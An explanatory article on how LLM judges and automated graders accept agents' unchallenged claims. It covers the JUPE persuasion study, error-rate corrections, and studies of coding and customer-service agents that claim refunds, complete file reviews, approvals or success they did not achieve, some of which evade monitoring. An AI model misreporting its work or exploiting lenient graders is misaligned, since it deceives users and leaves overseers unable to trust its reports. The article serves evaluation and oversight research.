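# How LLM judges and automated graders accept unchallenged claims in evaluations

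## What is an automated grader, and when is a claim unchallenged?

An automated grader is a language model that scores or classifies the output of another AI system. Companies and researchers use graders to compare chatbots, select training data, check whether AI agents (models that act through software tools such as a booking system or a code editor) have finished their tasks, and test models for dangerous behaviour. The graded text often contains statements about its own quality or about what its author did, and the grader may be unable to verify them.

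In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The database has no record of either action. No error message appears and no human takes over, so the customer leaves thinking that the money is coming. Advani calls this false success, which means that the agent says a task is complete when ground truth (the correct verdict, established independently of the agent's words) shows that it is not. A grader that reads only the conversation sees the customer's request and the agent's claim to have met it.

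### What a grader receives and returns

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for any logic that scores part of an agent's performance, whether code, a human or a model applies it. Here the word means only a language model that does this scoring, which many papers call a judge.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form of automated grading as ŷ = J(x, C). The grader J takes the graded material x and a supplied context C, and returns a verdict ŷ. The material may be a single answer, a summary, a research report or a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's run with its messages, reasoning, actions and tool outputs. The context usually includes the task, and may also include a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) or a reference answer (a known correct answer for comparison). The verdict can be a score, a category, a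 written critique or a preference between two candidates. Apart from x and C, the grader has only what it learned in training, unless its designers also give it tools to look things up.

The contents of x and C vary widely, even within one study. In one of Advani's conditions, the judge read a whole customer-service trajectory and decided whether the agent had completed the task. In another, Advani removed the agent's closing message. In a further version, Advani removed all of the agent's prose, leaving the user's requests, the tool calls and the tool results. For AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, the judge saw a bare list of the agent's calls to the apps, sometimes with the task above it. In every case, the judge returned a true-or-false field for "completed" and a confidence between 0 and 1.

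*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the opposite design. Its judge reads the agent's final reply and saved report, but not the transcript, the workspace or the raw tool output. It also receives a measurement of which files' contents reached the agent. If the agent did not cover every file, the judge classifies how the report handles the gap, such as by admitting it or leaving it out. A grader that sees less of the trajectory can therefore be better at catching a false claim, provided that someone has measured the relevant fact and put it in the prompt.

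Evaluators accept these limits largely because of volume and cost. As You and colleagues point out, human annotation is slow and expensive, annotators disagree with one another, and some evaluations have to run continuously while a model is in training. Safety testing can also produce far more text than people can read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of graders that score attacks on models, includes one attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per harmful request. The audit uses 6,642 human labels, but its annotators reviewed only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Checks written in code are even cheaper, and Anthropic recommends them wherever they are sufficient, but they tend to reject valid answers that their designers did not foresee.

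### Claims about work, about the world and about permission

A claim here is any statement in the graded material that the grader could treat as true. It helps to sort claims by what would show whether they are true.

Some claims are about work done, such as "I ran the tests" or "I issued the refund". Checking them requires evidence outside the agent's own prose, such as a row in a database, the output of the test program or a message on the mail server. Anthropic's guide calls the final state of the environment the outcome. In its example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The full trajectory contains some of this evidence in its tool outputs, but a grader that reads only the final message gets none of it.

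Even a full trajectory needs to be read carefully. In one run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent was booking flights through a web page. It clicked an element, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown the result, and declared the step a success. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". A grader could verify that the calendar events exist, but nothing in the record supports the booking they describe.

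A reference answer, a proof, a hidden test or an authoritative source can settle a claim about the world, such as "this answer is correct" or "this is the recommended dose". Graders of exam-style questions often receive the reference answer, but open-ended work may not have one, and the grader then relies on its training. You et al. give the example of a dosage that has to match current prescribing information, which may be in neither the prompt nor the model's memory. Without a reference, a grader may also mark down a valid approach only because it is unfamiliar.

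The remaining claims concern reasons or permission, such as "I deleted the file because it was a duplicate" or "the user authorised this". A claim of permission needs a record from whoever has the power to grant it, made before the action and covering that particular action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an attachment to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window, and the confirmation is recorded in the agent's log. But the firm's policy requires a grant from a separate authorisation server, and there is none in that server's log. The agent's log entry shows that the interface registered a click, which is not authorisation under the policy.

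Better records allow a grader to check more claims, but not all of them. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) considers an approval record whose cryptographic fingerprint is stored with an outside party. The fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the record since a certain time, but not that the approver understood the consequences or that the approval was legally valid. An agent's reasons are even harder to verify, because a log can confirm that the agent deleted a file and that the file was a duplicate without showing why the agent deleted it.

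A grader seldom sees an independent record of permission. Zhao observes that agents often record their own approvals, so the same agent may write both the claim and the evidence for it. Such claims are sometimes false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined sessions from real use and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. The cases included agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents.

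### What "unchallenged" means

A claim is unchallenged if no participant has disputed it and no check has tested it by the time the grader gives its verdict. Many unchallenged claims are true, because the definition depends only on what has happened to the claim. A claim that has passed a check counts as challenged.

A program that queries the database challenges the airline agent's claim that it issued a refund, and so does a second model that objects that the conversation contains no refund. The grader can also challenge the claim by comparing the closing message with the tool outputs before it decides. A customer who thanks the agent for the refund does not challenge the claim. An instruction to be careful doesn't either, because it tests no particular claim. Labeling a claim as unverified doesn't help if the label is later dropped. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies notes in which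 "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" is shortened to "this action is authorized".

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first among the documented faults of LLM judges. These preferences are a separate problem from accepting unchallenged claims, because they can distort a verdict on a text that contains no false claim. Hidden instructions to the grader, such as a planted request for full marks, are also separate because they are an attack on the grading process, whereas an unchallenged claim may be an honest mistake.

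### Contradicted claims and unsettled claims

Suppose the airline agent called its refund tool and the tool returned an error. The visible evidence then contradicts the agent's claim, and a grader that accepts the claim has misread or ignored part of its prompt. A closer reading would fix the verdict, and a critic that points to the error might too. Now suppose the grader receives only the closing message. The visible evidence can't settle the claim, so a closer reading or a more capable grader wouldn't help much. Someone has to fetch the database record, or the grader has to be able to leave the question open.

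In between is the case where the trajectory contains no refund call at all, and the grader must decide whether that absence contradicts the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs its fact-checking judge to return "insufficient" whenever the evidence doesn't mention something. That is sensible when the evidence is a handful of retrieved passages. Under Zhao's rule for logs, however, a missing entry can contradict a claim, but only if the log that should contain it is complete for the period in question. By that standard, the missing refund call contradicts the claim if the trajectory records every tool call, and is inconclusive if someone shortened the trajectory before grading. For shortened records, the audit prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) instructs the grader to consider whether necessary evidence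 is hidden, and not to assume that the hidden steps either succeeded or failed.

Many graders have no verdict for a claim they cannot settle. Advani's judges had to answer true or false and could register doubt only through the confidence number. Anthropic advises evaluators to let a grader return "Unknown" when it lacks information. Zhao's scheme has three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undecidable) and requires the auditor to name the missing record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) is stricter about what counts as evidence and requires each claim to come with a pointer to its source. Its system cannot retrieve the source cited for a claim that the agent emailed a report, so it rejects the claim, keeps a record of it and returns the reason to its investigator. The rejection does not establish that the agent never sent the email.

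Graders do not always use the extra verdict when it is offered. Xu gave judges four labels for factual claims: supported, refuted, insufficient evidence and conflicting evidence, the last meaning that material evidence exists on both sides. On 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, four recent judges picked a side 21% to 48% of the time, although the prompt told them not to. They did so at similar rates on claims the dataset labels as "insufficient". Xu notes that nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels for conflicting claims, so the exact rates are uncertain. Xu also points out that retrieving more evidence can in principle fix a verdict on insufficient evidence, but not a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, because no evidence was missing.

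### Two ways to be wrong

A grader that has to accept or reject can make two errors. For the refund they look like this:

| | The database shows the refund | The database shows no refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts "refund issued" | Correct acceptance | False acceptance (false positive) |
| Grader rejects "refund issued" | False rejection (false negative) | Correct rejection |

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which studies graders of agents that operate phone apps, shows how each error occurs. False acceptances occur when the final screen merely resembles the right one, when the agent did only part of the task, or when it missed a condition such as "cheapest". False rejections include tasks that the agent completed but whose effect doesn't appear in any screenshot, such as a setting that changed internally. In these cases, the claim is true but unsettled.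 A grader that rejects everything it cannot confirm will avoid many false acceptances but will also fail a good deal of honest work.

Accepting an unchecked claim can also cause a false rejection, if the claim is that something went wrong. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a 2026 study of judges that can run their own checks, a judge assessed a database migration. It counted the inserted rows, checked the assigned IDs and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success. But its prompt also contained an expert's assertion that the agent had failed. The judge deferred to the expert and returned "no" with a confidence of 0.7.

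The word "positive" can mean something different in safety evaluations than in task grading. In task grading, a positive verdict means that the agent succeeded, so a false positive makes the system look better than it is. Evaluators of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model produce content that it should refuse) call a successful attack a positive, so a false positive makes the model look more dangerous than it is. For example, if a model announces detailed instructions for a dangerous procedure and then writes nonsense, a grader that accepts the announcement without checking what follows will record a successful attack.

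Whether that verdict is an error depends on what the evaluation is supposed to measure. The human annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged willingness to comply, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. By that standard, labeling the nonsense instructions harmful might well be correct, but it would be a false positive in an evaluation of what an attacker could do with the answer.

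## How is the acceptance of unchecked claims measured?

When a grader passes bad work, the cause may be a hard task, a weak grader or a claim that the grader accepted without checking. To isolate the effect of the claim, researchers keep the task and answer the same, change only the accompanying text, and compare the verdicts. A grader that assessed only the answer would give the same verdict each time, apart from random variation.

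### One answer with different explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied this design to questions about images. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, and 96 of its answers were wrong. The judge sees the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. It rates the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct", and the first two count as rejections. Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges from five model families, from an open model with 2 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

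Each judge assessed the same answers with different text beside them. A plain justification is an 80-to-100-word explanation by GPT-5.4 mini of why the answer is right. A chain of thought is the reasoning that the model produced along with the answer. For the persuasion condition, the model rewrote that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as expert endorsement, compliments or threats. It wrote two versions per technique, one with access to the image and one without. One control, the vacuous text, is a fixed passage that mentions "key visual elements" without naming any. The other, the mismatched text, is a chain of thought from another question in the same domain.

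Because judges can see the image, JUPE mostly tests whether they accept claims that the image contradicts. It is less informative about claims that the image can neither confirm nor refute.

These are the mean rates for the 14 judges on the main set:

| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
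| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, a chain of thought by 13.8, and persuasion by 12.5. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with the size of the effect. The most rhetorical technique, threats, lowered rejection by 15.2 points when the writer had the image, while the least rhetorical, a dense presentation of information, lowered it by 14.4. A filter for manipulative language would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

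The controls show that extra text alone doesn't make judges lenient. Judges rejected slightly more answers with vacuous text than with no text. With mismatched text, they rejected far more, including over half of the right answers, although the prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct. They evidently used the explanation as evidence about the answer, so a matching explanation made them more likely to accept the answer.

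When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of those they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because several judges ran with random sampling and the order of the four options varied. With vacuous text in the same format, the judges accepted only 10%, which gives an estimate of this background rate.

### Exceptions and repetitions

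Results for individual judges varied widely around the averages. The rate at which open models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points in each of the three plausible conditions, and the rate for four of the six commercial models fell by between 4 and 13 points. The other two commercial models rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, depending on the condition, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%.

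Cai and colleagues explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna separately. Gemini became slightly stricter whenever text accompanied the answer, by almost the same amount for vacuous text as for a real argument, so the content of the explanation seems to have made little difference. Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw explanations, but vacuous text improved it too. Luna's resistance didn't carry over to a second set of questions, where explanations made it more accepting.

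The reasoning settings may explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. Cai and colleagues gave each commercial judge the least reasoning its maker allows, and that minimum is higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the other Gemini models. More reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem completely, though, because explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

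The main effect persisted when Cai and colleagues changed the model that wrote the justifications and the set of questions. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain justifications, rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, almost the same as with GPT-5.4 mini. The second set of questions asked about objects in photographs, and Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations. On these questions, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. Drawing a red box around the object that the answer named lowered the rejection rate to 50.3%, even though the box only showed where the wrong object was.

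The explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers merged it with the answer into one response, as most chatbots do, and by about 14 points when the two were separate. The researchers also tried five changes to the judge's instructions, with uneven results.

### Separating leniency from discrimination

In the three plausible conditions, judges rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. The explanations could have made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or lowered their standard for accepting an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, has a separate measure for each possibility.

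The theory assumes that the judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it seems and accepts every answer above some cut-off. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Discriminability (d') is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The decision criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A judge with c = 0 accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones, and a judge with a negative c is biased towards accepting answers.

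Cai and colleagues calculate both from the correct rejection rate (CRR), which is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR), which is the share of right answers that it rejects:

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. Without explanations, the mean rates of 42.4% and 23.3% become −0.192 and −0.729, which gives a d' of about 0.54 and a c of about −0.46. With plain justifications, the mean rates of 29.7% and 12.6% become −0.533 and −1.146, which gives a d' of about 0.61 and a c of about −0.84. The judges' ability to separate right from wrong hardly changed, but their standard for acceptance fell considerably.

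The calculation above uses the mean rates. Cai and colleagues calculated d' and c for each judge and then averaged the changes, which can give a different result because the z-transform is nonlinear. Their figures are close to those above. The criterion fell by 0.39 on average (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and it moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges. Discriminability rose by 0.04, but its interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the data are consistent with a modest gain or loss.

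An evaluator could in principle correct a shift in the criterion alone by using a stricter cut-off, but no cut-off would make up for a collapse in discriminability. Even a stricter cut-off would not have made these judges good, because a d' of 0.54 is low. A judge with that d' and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would reject about 61% of wrong answers and 39% of right ones.

### Why accuracy hides the shift

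Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% without explanations to between 56.4% and 56.7% with them. With plain justifications, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of only about 3 correct verdicts out of 180. For Gemma 3-27B, one of Google's open models, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

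The net effect on accuracy depends on the share of wrong answers. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same average changes would raise accuracy by about 8 points, and the more lenient judge would look like an improvement.

Cai and colleagues also warn against relying on the flip rate, the share of a judge's correct rejections that turn into acceptances. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then flips on 40 has the same flip rate as one that rejects 4 and flips on 2, but the first judge's flips let through 20 times as many wrong answers. The 36–39% figure for confident rejections has a similar form, so it should be reported with the absolute rates.

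### How false acceptance distorts a score

JUPE measures how much an explanation changes a verdict. To measure the error in a published score, an evaluator also needs to know how often the grader accepts correct items and how often it accepts incorrect ones, under the conditions where it will be used.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimated these rates for feedback on students' code in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged all of it. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version, the test results and the feedback. The judges were told that the feedback came from a teaching assistant and might be invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

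Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). The task had no version without the claims, so these figures show how lenient the judges were overall, but not how much of the leniency came from the wording of the feedback.

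The judges looked reliable because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the group's summary of the project, describes the judges as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

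The effect on a score follows from two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right items that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong items that it accepts. In JUPE's terms, TPR is 1 − IRR and FPR is 1 − CRR. The score that the grader reports is then, on average:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Suppose TPR is 96% and FPR is 75%, which are roughly the Singapore figures. A system that is always wrong would score 75%, one that is right 50% of the time would score 85.5% (0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.75), and one that is right 70% of the time would score 89.7%. The real improvement of 20 points between the last two systems shows up as a difference of about 4 points, which noise could easily hide.

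An imperfect grader overstates low true rates and understates high ones, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains. The two errors cancel out when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 95% for the rough Singapore figures. The six models with human labels had true rates between 86.5% and 95.4%, so the average inflation there was small. The largest error by a single judge was an underestimate, a score of 75.2% for one model's feedback when the experts' figure was 92.8%.

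A strict grader can understate a score even when it appears to agree with humans equally well. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a language-model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because an answer was correct but lacked detail. It scored the system at 62.1%, while the humans scored it at 72.0%. If a system were right half of the time, this judge would score it at about 44% and the rough Singapore judge at 85.5%, although the two judges' rates of agreement with humans differ by only a few points.

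### Correcting the score

If the two rates are known, an evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders. In the example above, (0.855 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) gives the true rate of 50%. The correction requires the grader to accept right items more often than wrong ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

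The correction becomes unreliable well before its denominator reaches zero. For the rough Singapore figures the denominator is 0.21, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost five. Errors in the FPR also distort the result. If an evaluator measured the FPR as 80% when it was really 75%, the observed score of 85.5% would give a corrected rate of 34% instead of 50%.

Evaluators estimate TPR and FPR by running the grader on items with known labels. Only the wrong items provide information about the FPR, so a small validation set can leave it poorly estimated. A random sample of 100 items from the Singapore data would contain only seven or eight wrong ones. Even with 100 right and 100 wrong items, a formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 22 points either way, assuming the rough Singapore rates, a true rate of 50% and a test set so large that it adds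 no uncertainty. They suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then labelling more of whichever type, right or wrong, adds most to the uncertainty.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a better grader. A model judged whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. On a labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The authors resampled these counts 10,000 times so that the final confidence intervals included the uncertainty in the error rates. They stated that the method assumes the same error rates for all pairs.

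When a judge flags no defects in a batch, the correction returns an estimate of zero or below, whatever the true number is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looks for defects in conversations with transaction agents. In one batch, the judge flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Only independent labels can reveal the defects in such a batch.

### When error rates differ between models

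Comparing two models is harder than scoring one because the grader's error rates can differ between them. Evaluators often measure these rates on one model's output and apply them to another's, which is valid only if the rates are the same for both. Jain and colleagues assume equal rates in their statistical correction and call this a strong assumption.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when a judge's error rates differ between the models it compares. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The judges' raw scores put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, further from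 the truth. The confidence intervals excluded zero each time, which made the wrong result look statistically secure.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. A different method starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge's scores only to refine it. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, well above the true gap.

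The mathematics questions in the same study show why a quick check for differing error rates can be unreliable. The two models were practically tied on these questions, and the data gave no clear sign that the judges' error rates differed between them. Applying one set of rates to both models still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

JUPE suggests that one reason error rates would differ is that models present their answers differently. If two models are each right half of the time, but one gives bare answers and the other adds plain justifications, then with JUPE's mean rates the first would score about 67% and the second about 79%. An evaluator who corrected the second score using error rates measured on bare answers would estimate the model's true accuracy at 111%. The FPR depends partly on the text being graded, so it can change whenever a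 new model writes more convincingly.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the grader's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when those rates are poor or unequal. Switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable number is not a solution.

### Where the correct verdicts come from

Every rate above depends on ground truth. For an agent's actions, it usually comes from the state of the environment after the run. For code, it can come from hidden tests, which the author of the code has not seen. Neither method relies on what the agent says about its work, but both check only what their designers thought of, so a program may pass every hidden test and still contain an error.

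For questions with a single answer, JUPE uses a simpler comparison. It checks each answer against the one in the source dataset using fixed rules, such as accepting numbers within 5% of it. When the rules can't determine whether the two answers match, a language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, decides whether they mean the same thing. Qwen3-VL-32B is also one of the 14 judges, but for this task it is given only the two answers and no explanation.

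Four people checked a sample of the questions and found about 93% of the dataset answers correct, so a few of JUPE's "wrong" answers are probably right and the absolute rates are slightly inaccurate. The drop in rejection is more reliable, because every condition uses the same labels and a labelling mistake cannot make a judge change its verdict.

Open-ended work usually needs human labels. Jain and colleagues spent about 200 person-hours labelling the feedback of five models. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the annotators have settled any disagreements before anyone calculates an error rate. What the labels can measure also depends on which items the annotators see. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only responses that a judge had already flagged, so their labels cannot measure how many harmful responses that judge missed.

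### Why agreement on easy items is weak validation

Evaluators commonly justify a grader by its agreement with human raters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) traces a well-known figure of over 80% agreement to a study of general chat tasks, and adds that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Agreement can be high because few items in the set are wrong, as in Singapore, or because the wrong ones are easy to spot.

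In JUPE, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. Without explanations, the judges rejected 84% of these answers, twice the rate for the wrong answers in the main set, which were the model's genuine mistakes. Validation on the easy set alone would have missed most of the false acceptances. The judges answered 93% of the easy questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection rate for the wrong answers to about 77%.

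LLM judges that agree with humans on one criterion may not agree with them as much on another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared ratings from five LLM judges and three humans, who all rated the same answers on three criteria. For task quality, which raters could largely verify, agreement between judges and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans. For two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high. In a study of summaries, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that good overall agreement can hide items that are easy for people but hard for language models. Such items were especially common when the criterion was consistency.

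Small samples make the problem worse. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases, though this depended partly on which of the judge's repeated verdicts was sampled. If ten answers in such a sample were wrong, a judge that accepts a quarter of all wrong answers would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten.

A test that uses only ordinary items can fail to distinguish a weak grader from a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how well judges choose the better of two responses. On PandaLM, a set of everyday comparisons with human labels, a model with 1.7 billion parameters chose correctly 77.9% of the time and a related model with 32 billion parameters 76.9%. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the smaller model scored 46.3%, slightly worse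 than guessing, and the larger one 67.8%.

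## Do graders believe an agent's account of its own work?

Several 2026 studies compared agents' reports with their logs, or with the state in which they left their work, and found false claims often enough that a grader that accepts every report can do harm.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested whether agents truthfully report how many files they read. Its five tasks were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files for each task fit into every model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line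 tools, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as reviewed if the agent's tool outputs contained at least one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In these incomplete runs, agents explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. The share of incomplete runs with a false claim or an unmentioned gap ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

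Models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap, it always either admitted it or falsely claimed a complete review. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. A grader can accept or reject an explicit claim, but when the agent doesn't mention a gap, the grader has to notice that something is missing. Of all 1,140 runs, 35.9% ended with an explicit false claim.

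The false claims often hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (76.8%), but they at least warned the reader.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which do part of the work and report back. Agents required to use subagents covered more files, but they still falsely claimed completeness in 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete. An agent that reads its subagents' reports is in much the same position as a grader that reads an agent's account of its work. The paper cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

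These rates come from long, tedious reviews. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they report that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary use instead. They took 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, so some of these claims may be true.

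Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. In the rest, agents misreported numbers, actions or test results, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave unsupported technical explanations. The sample leaves out false claims that no user noticed.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request (the proposed change the user wanted updated) did not change. In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on was of the previous version. A grader looking for signs of effort would have found many in both sessions.

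The newest models may be less likely to claim success when they have failed. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with three attempts at each. A hidden program checked the physical outcome without telling the agent the result. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and claimed success in 3 of those (15.0%). Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 34.2% of its 38 failures with one set of control software and in 26.8% of its 41 failures with another.

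Many of Opus 5's failed attempts ended when it ran out of time or tool calls, before it could make a claim. Its figures would otherwise be higher. Among the failures in which it did state an outcome, it claimed success about half the time (13 of 27 and 11 of 23), compared with 3 of 17 for GPT-6 Astra. These counts are too small to give precise rates.

### False success in customer service

Advani measured false success on a larger scale with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The 9,876 runs came from the public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run succeeds if the final database state matches the expected one, whatever the agent says. Of these runs, 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

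Advani then sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, and those such as "I cannot" or "unable to process" marked an honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
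| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. Other passages in the paper give slightly different ranges for airline and retail, the widest being 44–52%. False success occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail runs and 0.4% of all telecom runs. The share of failures that Advani classed as false successes also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

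In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the database. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false success, but presents it as a hypothesis because the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Telecom agents troubleshoot devices, whereas several of the phrases Advani searched for are about refunds, bookings and orders. The telecom figure also rests on only 15 cases. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

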